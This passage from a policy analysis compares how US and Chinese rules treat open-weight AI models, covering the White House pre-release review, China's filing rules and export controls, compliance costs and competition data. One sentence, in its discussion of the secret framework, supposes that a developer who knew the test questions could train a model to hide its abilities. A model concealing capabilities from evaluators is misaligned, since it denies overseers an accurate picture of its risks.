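Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government influenced who could use GPT-5.6 early and when everyone else could. Two weeks before, it had applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, which Conner reads as an implicit threat to any company that refuses a request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation that Conner's side favours, also described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Nolan's article. He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy.

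The administration says that the review is voluntary and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its fact sheet on the order, presents the policy as advancing innovation and strengthening cybersecurity. The signed order supports this to some extent, because it gives the government a third of the time the May draft allowed. OpenAI also agreed to the preview, and no official appears to have forbidden the launch.

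The administration is legally right, because no rule required OpenAI to get permission for GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market when it postponed a public launch until officials approved. Conner can only infer that the competitor's removal influenced the delay, since OpenAI described the preview as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government. One 13-day delay is also little evidence of how officials will handle later models. Still, "a licence in practice" fairly describes how the review worked for OpenAI that summer.

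Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. His proposed safeguards would apply to restrictions on both open-weight and closed models.

The dispute over licensing also affects how much an open developer benefits from the exclusion. If the review works as a licence, the exclusion frees the developer from waiting for permission. If the review is truly voluntary, the exclusion removes no burden, because the developer could have declined anyway, and it might deprive the developer of a useful government security test.

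### Arguments about the exclusion

According to Nolan, some observers, whom she does not name, think the exclusion helps companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles. A company well behind gains little, since its models would probably not count as state of the art even if they were closed. The benefit is greater for a company about to reach the frontier that wants to publish its weights without a month's delay. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American open models as alternatives to Chinese ones.

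Some critics think the exclusion of open-weight models helps China. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost, which is probably not what they want". Kyle Chan of Brookings noted that many of the best open models are Chinese. In his view, the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

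Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, replied that the review "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. His argument is convincing about the review itself, which depends on companies that want good relations with the American government. A Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer. Reviewing only American open models would delay them while their Chinese competitors released models freely. Extending the review to American open models would also not remove the advantage Chinese developers gain over American closed models, which may have to wait for the government.

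The government has considered other measures against Chinese models. In 2025 it discussed an order that would let American companies host these models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered using the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements, to cut off American access. Officials also discussed an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. In August, Axios described the administration's approach as "far from resolved".

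Nolan also reports, without naming anyone, that small open-source developers fear customers will choose closed models because the government has "approved" them. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*, an article for the payments industry, shows how this could happen. It predicts that banks and merchants will ask whether a model was eligible for government review, whether the developer submitted it and which findings the developer can share. A developer of open models would have to answer that its model was not eligible.

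The fear is plausible, but none of these reports identifies a customer who has switched for this reason. PYMNTS points out that the government's tests cannot show whether a model is safe inside a particular payment system, so a bank would still have to do much of its own checking. Letting open developers submit models voluntarily would largely solve the problem. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

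### The briefing and the unpublished text

Open developers also complain that officials explained the framework mainly to their larger competitors. In September, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) cited a Semafor report that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the discussions. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present. SmarterX, citing the New York Times, puts the number at about a dozen. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists "a variety of smaller companies" among those present.

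The complaint therefore seems fair for most independent open developers, but open models had some representation. Meta took part, as did staff from Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that participants discussed open-source models. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that Reflection AI, a start-up that works on open models, attended an earlier briefing in May on the draft order.

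Officials have not published the framework, so closed developers who missed the briefing have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms, a problem that Semafor raised on the day of the meeting. Open developers have to rely on an exclusion they cannot read. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text, arguing that secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories. Representative Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

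*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the administration's defenders answer that the framework concerns national security and is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of the Center for AI Policy's permit scheme, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction seems right, because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to hide its abilities, while publishing the definition of a covered model would not create that risk.

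*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. The group also requested documents that identify the trusted partners and the legal authority for the review. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement with the group.

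The government withheld the framework under three exemptions in the Act. One covers classified information, another information that other laws protect, and the third mainly covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The third fits awkwardly with a finished document that officials had already discussed with outside companies. No court ruling on the refusal appears to be public.

### Plans to include open models

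The exclusion may be temporary. At the August briefing, officials told industry representatives that they were considering whether to extend the review to open models, according to Mitchell's unnamed sources. The next day, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might face review later if their capabilities improved sharply, citing unnamed people. According to PYMNTS, WIRED then reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. As of early December, officials do not appear to have announced such a change.

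The agencies could easily amend the definition by removing the condition that a covered model be closed. Open developers who wanted a government test could then ask for one, while those well behind the frontier would still be outside the review. But to act on dangers they discovered later, the agencies would also have to revise the assurance about open models after release.

The staged approach that officials used for GPT-5.6 would need more adjustment for open weights. An open developer could also start by offering the model to a small group of partners through its own service. But officials would need to raise any objection before the developer published the weights, and under the order they could only ask it to wait.

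## China's filing rules and draft AI laws

The White House review explicitly excludes open models. China's main rule on generative AI mostly doesn't cover them either, because it applies to services for the public and a file of weights is not obviously a service. A chatbot that runs on those weights is a service, and its operator normally has to complete a government filing before launch. Separately, since October 2026 some developers have had to register before releasing a model's weights abroad.

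### Filing before a public launch

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services with six other agencies in July 2023. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes nearly any public chatbot, must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator.

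The company assesses its own model, then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with the company's test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. Provincial officials test the model and pass the file to the national regulator. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set the pass marks. Evaluators draw 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer.

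In practice, a company waits for a filing number before it opens a chatbot to the public, rather than simply submitting documents and proceeding. Baidu let invited users try its chatbot, Ernie Bot, from March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after officials had cleared it. By the end of 2024 the national regulator had accepted 302 services. For public chatbots, the filing process is closer to a licensing regime than anything in force in the EU or the American states.

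However, the assessment mainly covers content. Its list of 31 risks starts with breaches of "core socialist values" and goes on to discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. A developer who avoids filing therefore mostly misses a censorship and consumer-protection check. The assessment does not test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Research and internal use

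Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) says the exclusion covers both research and internal applications, and counts it among the ways the final Measures are more tolerant than the April 2023 draft.

This exemption is based on activity and is wider than the EU's. A laboratory does not have to show that science is its sole purpose. A company that uses an unreleased model to write code for the next one is outside the Measures, whereas its position under the EU AI Act is uncertain. The exemption also has no size threshold, so a laboratory could train and use the most capable model in the country without filing anything, as long as the public cannot use it. Other laws, including those on data and cybersecurity, still apply.

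The exemption ends when the laboratory offers a service to the public, even for free, such as a website where anyone in China can question the university's chemistry model. A chatbot for the university's 40,000 students and staff is harder to classify, because the Measures do not define "the public". The best argument for exempting it is that only members of the university can log in, which makes it similar to a company's internal tool.

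### Open weights and the companies that host them

The Measures do not mention model weights. They define a provider as a person or organisation that uses generative AI to provide services, including through a programming interface "and other means". The more natural reading is that a developer who only uploads weights is not yet providing the service that the Measures regulate, because the weights generate nothing until somebody runs them. However, a regulator could interpret "other means" to include a download page.

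On that reading, whoever offers the model to the public must file. The table shows how this applies to common cases.

| What happens to the model | Who has to file under the Measures |
|---|---|
| A university trains it and uses it in experiments | Nobody |
| The university publishes the weights and offers no service | Probably nobody |
| The developer runs a public chatbot on its own model | The developer |
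| Another company runs the unchanged weights in a public app | That company, perhaps by a shorter route |
| Another company fine-tunes the weights and offers the result to the public | That company, probably in full |
| A bank runs the weights for its own staff | Nobody |
| A foreign company serves only users outside mainland China | Nobody |

The shorter route, registration with the regulator's local office, is for apps that directly call a model that has already been through the full filing. By the end of 2024, 105 apps had used it. An app that sends its requests to the original developer's service clearly qualifies. A company that downloads the weights and runs the model itself has a weaker case, because it controls the filters and can change the model.

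The original developer's filing therefore matters even to people who never deal with the developer. TC260-003 required companies building on another developer's foundation model to use one that had been filed. Under that rule, a university that published weights without filing would not itself have broken any rule, but a Chinese start-up could not have built a public service on them. This may no longer hold, since a national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

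Dividing the duties this way means that the publisher is not responsible for other people's products. Such responsibility was one of the main complaints about California's SB 1047. The division also allows the weights to be published without requiring an official to review them first.

### The scholars' drafts

Two groups of Chinese academics have written drafts of a general AI law, neither of which is a government bill. The first comes from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) gives the original version in English. The draft centers on a "negative list" of products and services that could do serious harm. Those on the list need a permit, and the rest need only a filing.

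The model law's permit covers developing a listed product as well as supplying it, so a laboratory working on one would need a permit even if it kept its model private. This would be a large change from the Interim Measures, under which a laboratory can avoid filing by keeping its model from the public. How much academic research the permit covered would depend on the list, which a new national AI authority would write and update.

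The drafters have kept the list through two revisions and have given open source more attention each time. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) combines licensing based on the negative list with rules on open source and intellectual property, and Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported the open-source details as one of the main additions. The second version offers relief from liability on two sets of terms:

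- People who publish some of the code modules needed for AI development, free and under an open licence, are not liable if they explain the functions and safety risks clearly and prominently.
- People who provide a whole AI system free and open may have their liability reduced or removed, but they have to prove that they have a compliance system that meets national standards and have taken suitable safety measures.

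A student who posts a data-cleaning tool would meet the first set of terms with a good description page. The second set is much more demanding, and a university group without compliance staff might not meet it. Even with relief from liability, a developer would still need a permit before building a model on the negative list, including one it planned to share freely. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* keeps the permits and adds a "safe harbor" from liability for generative AI.

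Law professors from several universities published the other draft in March 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). This draft relies less on prior permission. It sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, and imposes extra duties only on "critical AI", which includes very capable foundation models and systems in critical infrastructure. It would also allow developers to train on copyrighted material in most cases. That could matter more to a university or a small open developer than an exemption from paperwork, since neither can easily pay to license large collections of text.

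Scholars' drafts sometimes directly shape Chinese legislation, but they can also go years without leading to a law. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that a team from the same academy drafted a personal information law in 2005 at the request of a government office. China did not pass such a law until 2021.

### Plans for a general law

China still plans to pass a general AI law. The National People's Congress, its legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. In November 2026, after a press conference by the state planning agency, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law.

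Meanwhile, the government has promoted open models through policy documents. A July 2025 action plan supports open-source platforms, according to a tracker by the law firm HSF Kramer. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, issued a month later, encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' performance. These documents give academics a reason to publish but do not exempt them from any rules. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention but sets no detailed duties for developers.

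In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping also called for open source and, in his next point, for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading the call for open source as a settled endorsement of open weights. He reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable.

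Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because going online in China involves several layers of identity checks and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to do so. This is a guess based partly on conversations with Chinese experts, but it fits well with the list of controlled technologies that the government proposed two months later.

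### The October 2026 export controls

Officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models since June. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI* (2026) reported meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and linked the plans to concern about American models such as Mythos. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's newsletter article *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

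On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Exporters may not send prohibited technology abroad, and they need a licence for restricted technology. This would be a licensing regime in the strict sense, but only for exports.

Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, gives several criteria that would put a model on the list, including training compute above 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capabilities among the world's top ten. Models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would be restricted whatever their size, and those trained on "core data" would be prohibited. A small medical model from a university hospital could therefore need a licence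 because of its training data.

The parameter threshold could catch models that a compute threshold misses. Take a model with 2.1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a tenth of 10^26 operations. The model is still restricted if the Chinese list counts all parameters, because the efficient design that kept it out of the EU's stricter class does not reduce that count.

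How a company takes a restricted model abroad matters as much as what the model can do. The commerce ministry's spokesperson described the main routes in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| Route abroad for restricted AI technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
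| Joint research using foreign resources | Automatic licence |
| Installed on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Other local deployment abroad | Licence |
| Access through a programming interface, website or app | Outside the controls |

Under an automatic licence, the developer reports the export and can go ahead almost at once. The ordinary procedure is much slower, because the ministry has 30 working days to review an application before the exporter may begin substantive negotiations, and another 15 to decide on the licence once there is a contract. This procedure would be hard to apply to a public download, which involves no contract with a named buyer.

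Under the Chinese draft, as under the American export rules, publishing a model would be easier than sending it to one foreign company. But the Chinese draft treats a new open release as an export and grants it an automatic licence. Officials would therefore know about a release beforehand, and could stop granting automatic licences if a future release worried them.

The draft is hardest to apply to cybersecurity. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, but only restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. An open release of vulnerability-finding technology would get a licence automatically, but malicious-code technology could not get one even if released openly. A strong general coding model may well be able to both find vulnerabilities and write malicious code, and the spokesperson said exporters must judge for themselves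 whether the interim registration rules cover their technology.

Those rules have applied since the day of the announcement. Until the new list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer a listed technology or license it for use abroad, stating the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The notice does not name open release among the cases that require registration, but an open licence lets people abroad use the technology. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported the clearance as a sign that business could continue as usual.

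The quick clearances that two prominent companies received do not show how officials would treat a model that alarmed them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so. Public comments on the list closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version. They can revise the list again without a new law, though under the draft, weights that are already public would stay outside the controls.

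## Whether exemptions preserve competition

The European Union, the White House and China all treat open models more leniently than closed ones in at least some rules. In Europe and the United States, supporters usually defend this leniency as a way to protect competition, as Stability AI did during the negotiations over the EU AI Act. They argue that approval costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small developer's budget. Companies that cannot afford to train a leading model can still compete by building on an open one. A rule that discourages open release would therefore leave the market to a few sellers of closed models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that a ban on open weights would give those sellers a legally protected "moat".

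Most existing and proposed rules are milder than a ban. They require reports, documents or tests, and their effect on competition depends partly on how much these cost.

### Estimates of compliance costs

Nobody appears to have measured what an approval rule would cost the developer of a frontier model. Estimates exist for testing and reporting duties, but none covers a law in its final form. The European estimates come from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), and the American ones come from Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) and *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025).

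| Rule | Estimated burden on each developer | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's 2023 draft of the EU AI Act | €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model | The Future Society |
| US reporting rule proposed in 2024 | 333 hours a year, if it covers 15 companies | Commerce Department |
| The same rule | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | The head of a cryptocurrency payments company |
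| The same rule | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year | Three language models |
| New York's RAISE Act before its amendment | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Several language models |

The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, assumed that to comply, a developer would need five extra people for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. It estimated the total cost at about €0.82 million for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €1.41 million for one trained with 10^26. Over the same range, the investment needed to build the model rises from €61 million to almost €2 billion, so the cost of compliance falls from 1.34 percent of the investment to 0.07 percent.

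The Future Society called these costs negligible, but its figures also support the critics' claim that compliance costs are mostly fixed, since a hundredfold increase in compute less than doubles them. The figures probably also understate the burden on small developers, because the investment figure at every size includes €41 million for staff, based on half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on computing power to train the base model DeepSeek-V3, and compliance at The Future Society's rates would have added roughly 15 to 20 percent to that. This comparison overstates the burden, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) notes that some analysts also doubt the figure.

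The final EU Act requires much less than the Parliament's draft did, so its open-source exemption saves developers little. The Future Society estimates that technical documentation costs only €20,000 to €30,000, a figure the European Commission calculated for high-risk systems. That is about three weeks' pay for the senior safety researchers in the same estimate. Most of the remaining paperwork cost is for a quality management system, which the final Act does not require for general-purpose models.

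The American figures are less reliable. The Commerce Department estimated 5,000 hours a year in total for between zero and 15 companies, and several trade associations, including CCIA, objected that this was far too low. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. Their answers for the same rule differ by a factor of four. Language models have no records of how long such work takes, so these are guesses, and Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic". Official estimates can also be badly wrong. A 2018 federal audit found one that was too low by as much as $270 million.

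Even the highest estimate for New York, 2,810 hours of work, would cost little compared with a frontier model. At $100 an hour, about what California's economists assumed for lawyers, the work would cost $281,000. That is less than 0.3 percent of the $100 million in computing costs that would have made a developer subject to the original bill.

None of these estimates includes the cost of waiting for permission. A large company can keep selling its previous model while officials examine the new one, but a start-up with a single product may have nothing else to sell. The closest empirical evidence comes from medical devices. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared device types for which the US Food and Drug Administration had relaxed its rules with those for which it had not. Deregulation led more companies to enter the market and increased the number and quality of new devices.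 Smaller, less experienced firms had the largest gains in innovation, and prices for medical procedures fell.

Rogers' study is good evidence that approval can keep small companies out of a market. It also found no increase in severe adverse events, apparently because product standards and liability after sale partly replaced prior review. That result is harder to apply to published weights, because nobody can recall them.

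### What an exemption saves at different sizes

Training a frontier model costs far more than complying with most of these rules. The computing alone cost an estimated $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, according to figures Taboga takes from Stanford's AI Index. Newer models probably cost much more. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that that year's frontier models would cost about $1 billion and the next generation perhaps $10 billion, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

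Saving a few hundred thousand dollars on compliance does not help a start-up raise $170 million for training. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval regulation could work, judged that the cost of training already kept most firms from developing frontier models. *SB 53 FAQs*, which explains an earlier text of California's law, estimates that a training run at the bill's compute threshold would cost tens of millions of dollars, too much for an early-stage start-up. Where a law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold already gives small firms most of the protection that supporters expect from an open-source exemption.

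An exemption is worth more where the threshold is low. Scaling down from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a run at the EU's 10^23 line for general-purpose models takes

(10^23 ÷ 3.8 × 10^25) × 30.8 million ≈ 81,000 chip-hours,

or about $160,000 at $2 an hour. Documentation costing €25,000 would then be a noticeable addition, though staff and failed experiments would increase the developer's total budget. The EU's exemption therefore helps mainly the developers of small models, who have little chance of challenging OpenAI or Google directly.

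Some rules, like the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, set conditions that an open developer could hardly meet however much it spent. Under such a rule, an exemption could determine whether anyone may publish a leading model, so the case for the exemption depends on how much open models add to competition.

### Prices and use of open models

Anyone with suitable machines can offer an open model as a service, and companies such as Groq, Cerebras and Together AI compete to run the same weights cheaply. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied prices and use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Open models cost 84 percent less than closed ones on average, and they usually caught up with the best closed models on standard tests within three to six months. Yet closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens and took more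 than 95 percent of the revenue.

In 2025, many users paid more for a closed model that scored worse than an available open one. Nagle and Yue estimate that if all of them had switched, they would have saved about $24.8 billion across the whole market that year. They put the value users already got from open models at only $350 million to $1.23 billion. They extrapolated both estimates from a platform with just under 1 percent of the market, and the $24.8 billion estimate leaves out any value buyers place on reliability, support and trust. Still, the difference suggests that most of the direct savings from open models had not yet reached users in 2025.

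Use then shifted quickly. Taboga estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four companies, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Most of the remaining traffic went to open models, and the rest went to other companies' closed ones. A similar change occurred on another platform, Vercel's gateway, where open-weight models rose from about 11 percent of tokens in April 2026 to 62 percent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

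Both platforms serve software developers, who can switch models fairly easily, and neither counts chatbot subscriptions or models that people run on their own machines. Companies seem more cautious when they put a model into a finished product. SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026 and found that 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. But only 51 percent of those using open models ran them in production, compared with 63 percent of those using closed models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes an earlier survey of large companies by the investor Andreessen Horowitz, which found that trust in the leading closed laboratories was growing.

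Closed models also still earn most of the revenue. Mozilla estimates that open models handle about a third of AI use but earn 4 percent of the revenue. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found almost no relation between a model's price and its use. A 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Because the study compares different models, it cannot show what would happen if one company cut its price, but the result is consistent with buyers keeping closed models for their most valuable work.

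Open models may also lower prices for people who never use them. Business Standard (2026) reports on a Mozilla study that found the cost of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. The study attributes much of the fall to Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek. This is plausible, because other companies had to respond to those models' prices. But chips and software also improved, and nobody seems to have separated the effects.

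The newest open models are not always cheap to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, cost $2,437 to run through a standard set of tests, while Grok 4.5, a closed model that scored slightly lower, cost $640. Kimi K3 still cost less than GPT-5.6 Sol, at $3,443, and Claude Fable 5, at $5,631.

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, worries that open models could harm competition in the long run by discouraging investment in better models. Stout replies that free substitutes are no threat as long as customers will pay for something better. The evidence so far supports Stout, because use of the four companies' closed models on OpenRouter grew almost fortyfold in 18 months even as those models lost market share. But open models still trailed the frontier during that period. If they caught up, closed developers might struggle to recover billions in training costs.

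### Research that needs the weights

Academics depend on open models for work that a closed service does not allow. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed about 550 papers that mention well-known open models and found 258 that needed access to the weights. It sorted the work into eight types, five of which are possible only with the weights, including compressing a model, combining it with another and continuing its general training. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings, mostly need the weights. The eighth is prompting, which works equally well with a closed model. In a comparison group of 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt them.

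Nearly 90 percent of the papers that needed weights had at least one academic author, and about half had an author from a company. The sample shows that many experiments would be impossible without open weights. But it consists largely of highly cited papers that name a model in the title or abstract, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of all AI research that depends on them.

Most of the models in these papers had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one processor or a small cluster. Training a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and far below the American thresholds of 10^26. Rules aimed at frontier models would therefore not affect most of this research, even without an exemption. Researchers who study how safeguards fail in the most capable models have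 more to lose, because they may need weights that only a developer above the threshold can publish.

Because of this dependence, a research exemption is of little use to a university if companies stop publishing their models, which was Fei-Fei Li's worry about California's SB 1047. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* extends the point to start-ups and governments, most of which will never be able to build a frontier model from scratch.

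### Large companies and open-washing

Some of the strongest supporters of open weights are among the industry's largest companies. Nvidia, Meta and IBM signed Microsoft's open letter in July 2026, along with much smaller companies such as Arcee AI. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the letter eventually had 235 signatories, including Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

These companies can profit from free models because they sell other things. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Alibaba and Microsoft rent out computing power, and Meta sells advertising. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so owners must expect to gain later. A company with other income can wait for those gains more easily than a start-up can.

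The stock market's reaction to Kimi K3 fits this explanation. In the two days after its release, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which also publish open models, fell by 35 and 17 percent. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open models but have large businesses elsewhere, fell by about 1 percent each. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 2 and 5 percent. Taboga warns that other news moved prices on the same days, so this is weak evidence about causes, but it suggests that a new open model can hurt small open developers more than the closed companies it is supposed to challenge.

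Critics questioned the link between openness and competition before most of these laws existed. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that even a fully open model leaves computing power, data and the main development tools with a few large companies, which can absorb outsiders' unpaid improvements and use the language of openness to resist regulation.

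In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse scored more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation and licence. They found that many models that companies called open source were "open weight" at best, and that the developers often withheld information about the training data. They called this "open-washing" and warned that the EU AI Act would reward it if regulators looked only at the licence. They wanted regulators to assess openness as a matter of degree.

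Data disclosure has got worse since then. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that models disclosing their training data fell from 79 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025) describes "open-source AI" as a misleading term inherited from software. The EU still asks qualifying open developers for only a summary of their training data.

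The record on concentration is more mixed. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022, but their share has since dropped sharply. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 to 39 percent, while Chinese models' share reached 41 percent over the past year. These groups can overlap. Longpre and colleagues see signs of new concentration around DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

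Many of the independents fine-tune or repackage other people's models, or compress them to run on ordinary computers, instead of training models from scratch. One such group, the LM Studio community, accounted for 16 percent of downloads of models less than a year old in the year to August 2025, more than any other developer. Open weights have let many people into this part of the market. Further up the supply chain, Widder and colleagues' argument about computing power still looks right. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, while open models were spreading.

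### Which exemptions help which developers

Open models have done more for the people who use, host and modify them than for new companies that train them. Those companies still have to pay for training, and Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that donated labour sustains much open-source software but cannot cover hardware and electricity. Companies can also lack the machines to meet demand, as Moonshot did when it had to stop taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3. An exemption solves neither problem, and its effect on competition depends heavily on its form.

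| Exemption | Who gains most | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Small developers, whether open or closed | Removes fixed costs where they take a large share of the budget |
| Open weights, from paperwork only | Developers of small open models | Slight, because the paperwork is cheap |
| Open weights, from approval or strict conditions | Developers of the strongest open models, including Meta and Alibaba, and the users and hosts of those models | Potentially large, if the rule would otherwise have stopped publication |
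| Research before release | Laboratories in companies and universities | Indirect, because the exemption ends before the product reaches the market |
| Universities | Universities that train their own large models | Very slight, because so few do |
| Fine-tuning below a compute limit | People who adapt and repackage models | Keeps open the part of the market with the most new entrants |

If the aim is to protect small companies, exempting companies below a certain size works better than exempting open weights, because it would cover a start-up that sells a closed model but not Meta or Alibaba. It also avoids a problem that small developers feared under the White House review, that customers might prefer models the government had tested. The case for exempting open weights is strongest when a rule would otherwise keep capable models from being published, because this would mainly hurt thousands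 of companies and researchers who never trained a model themselves.

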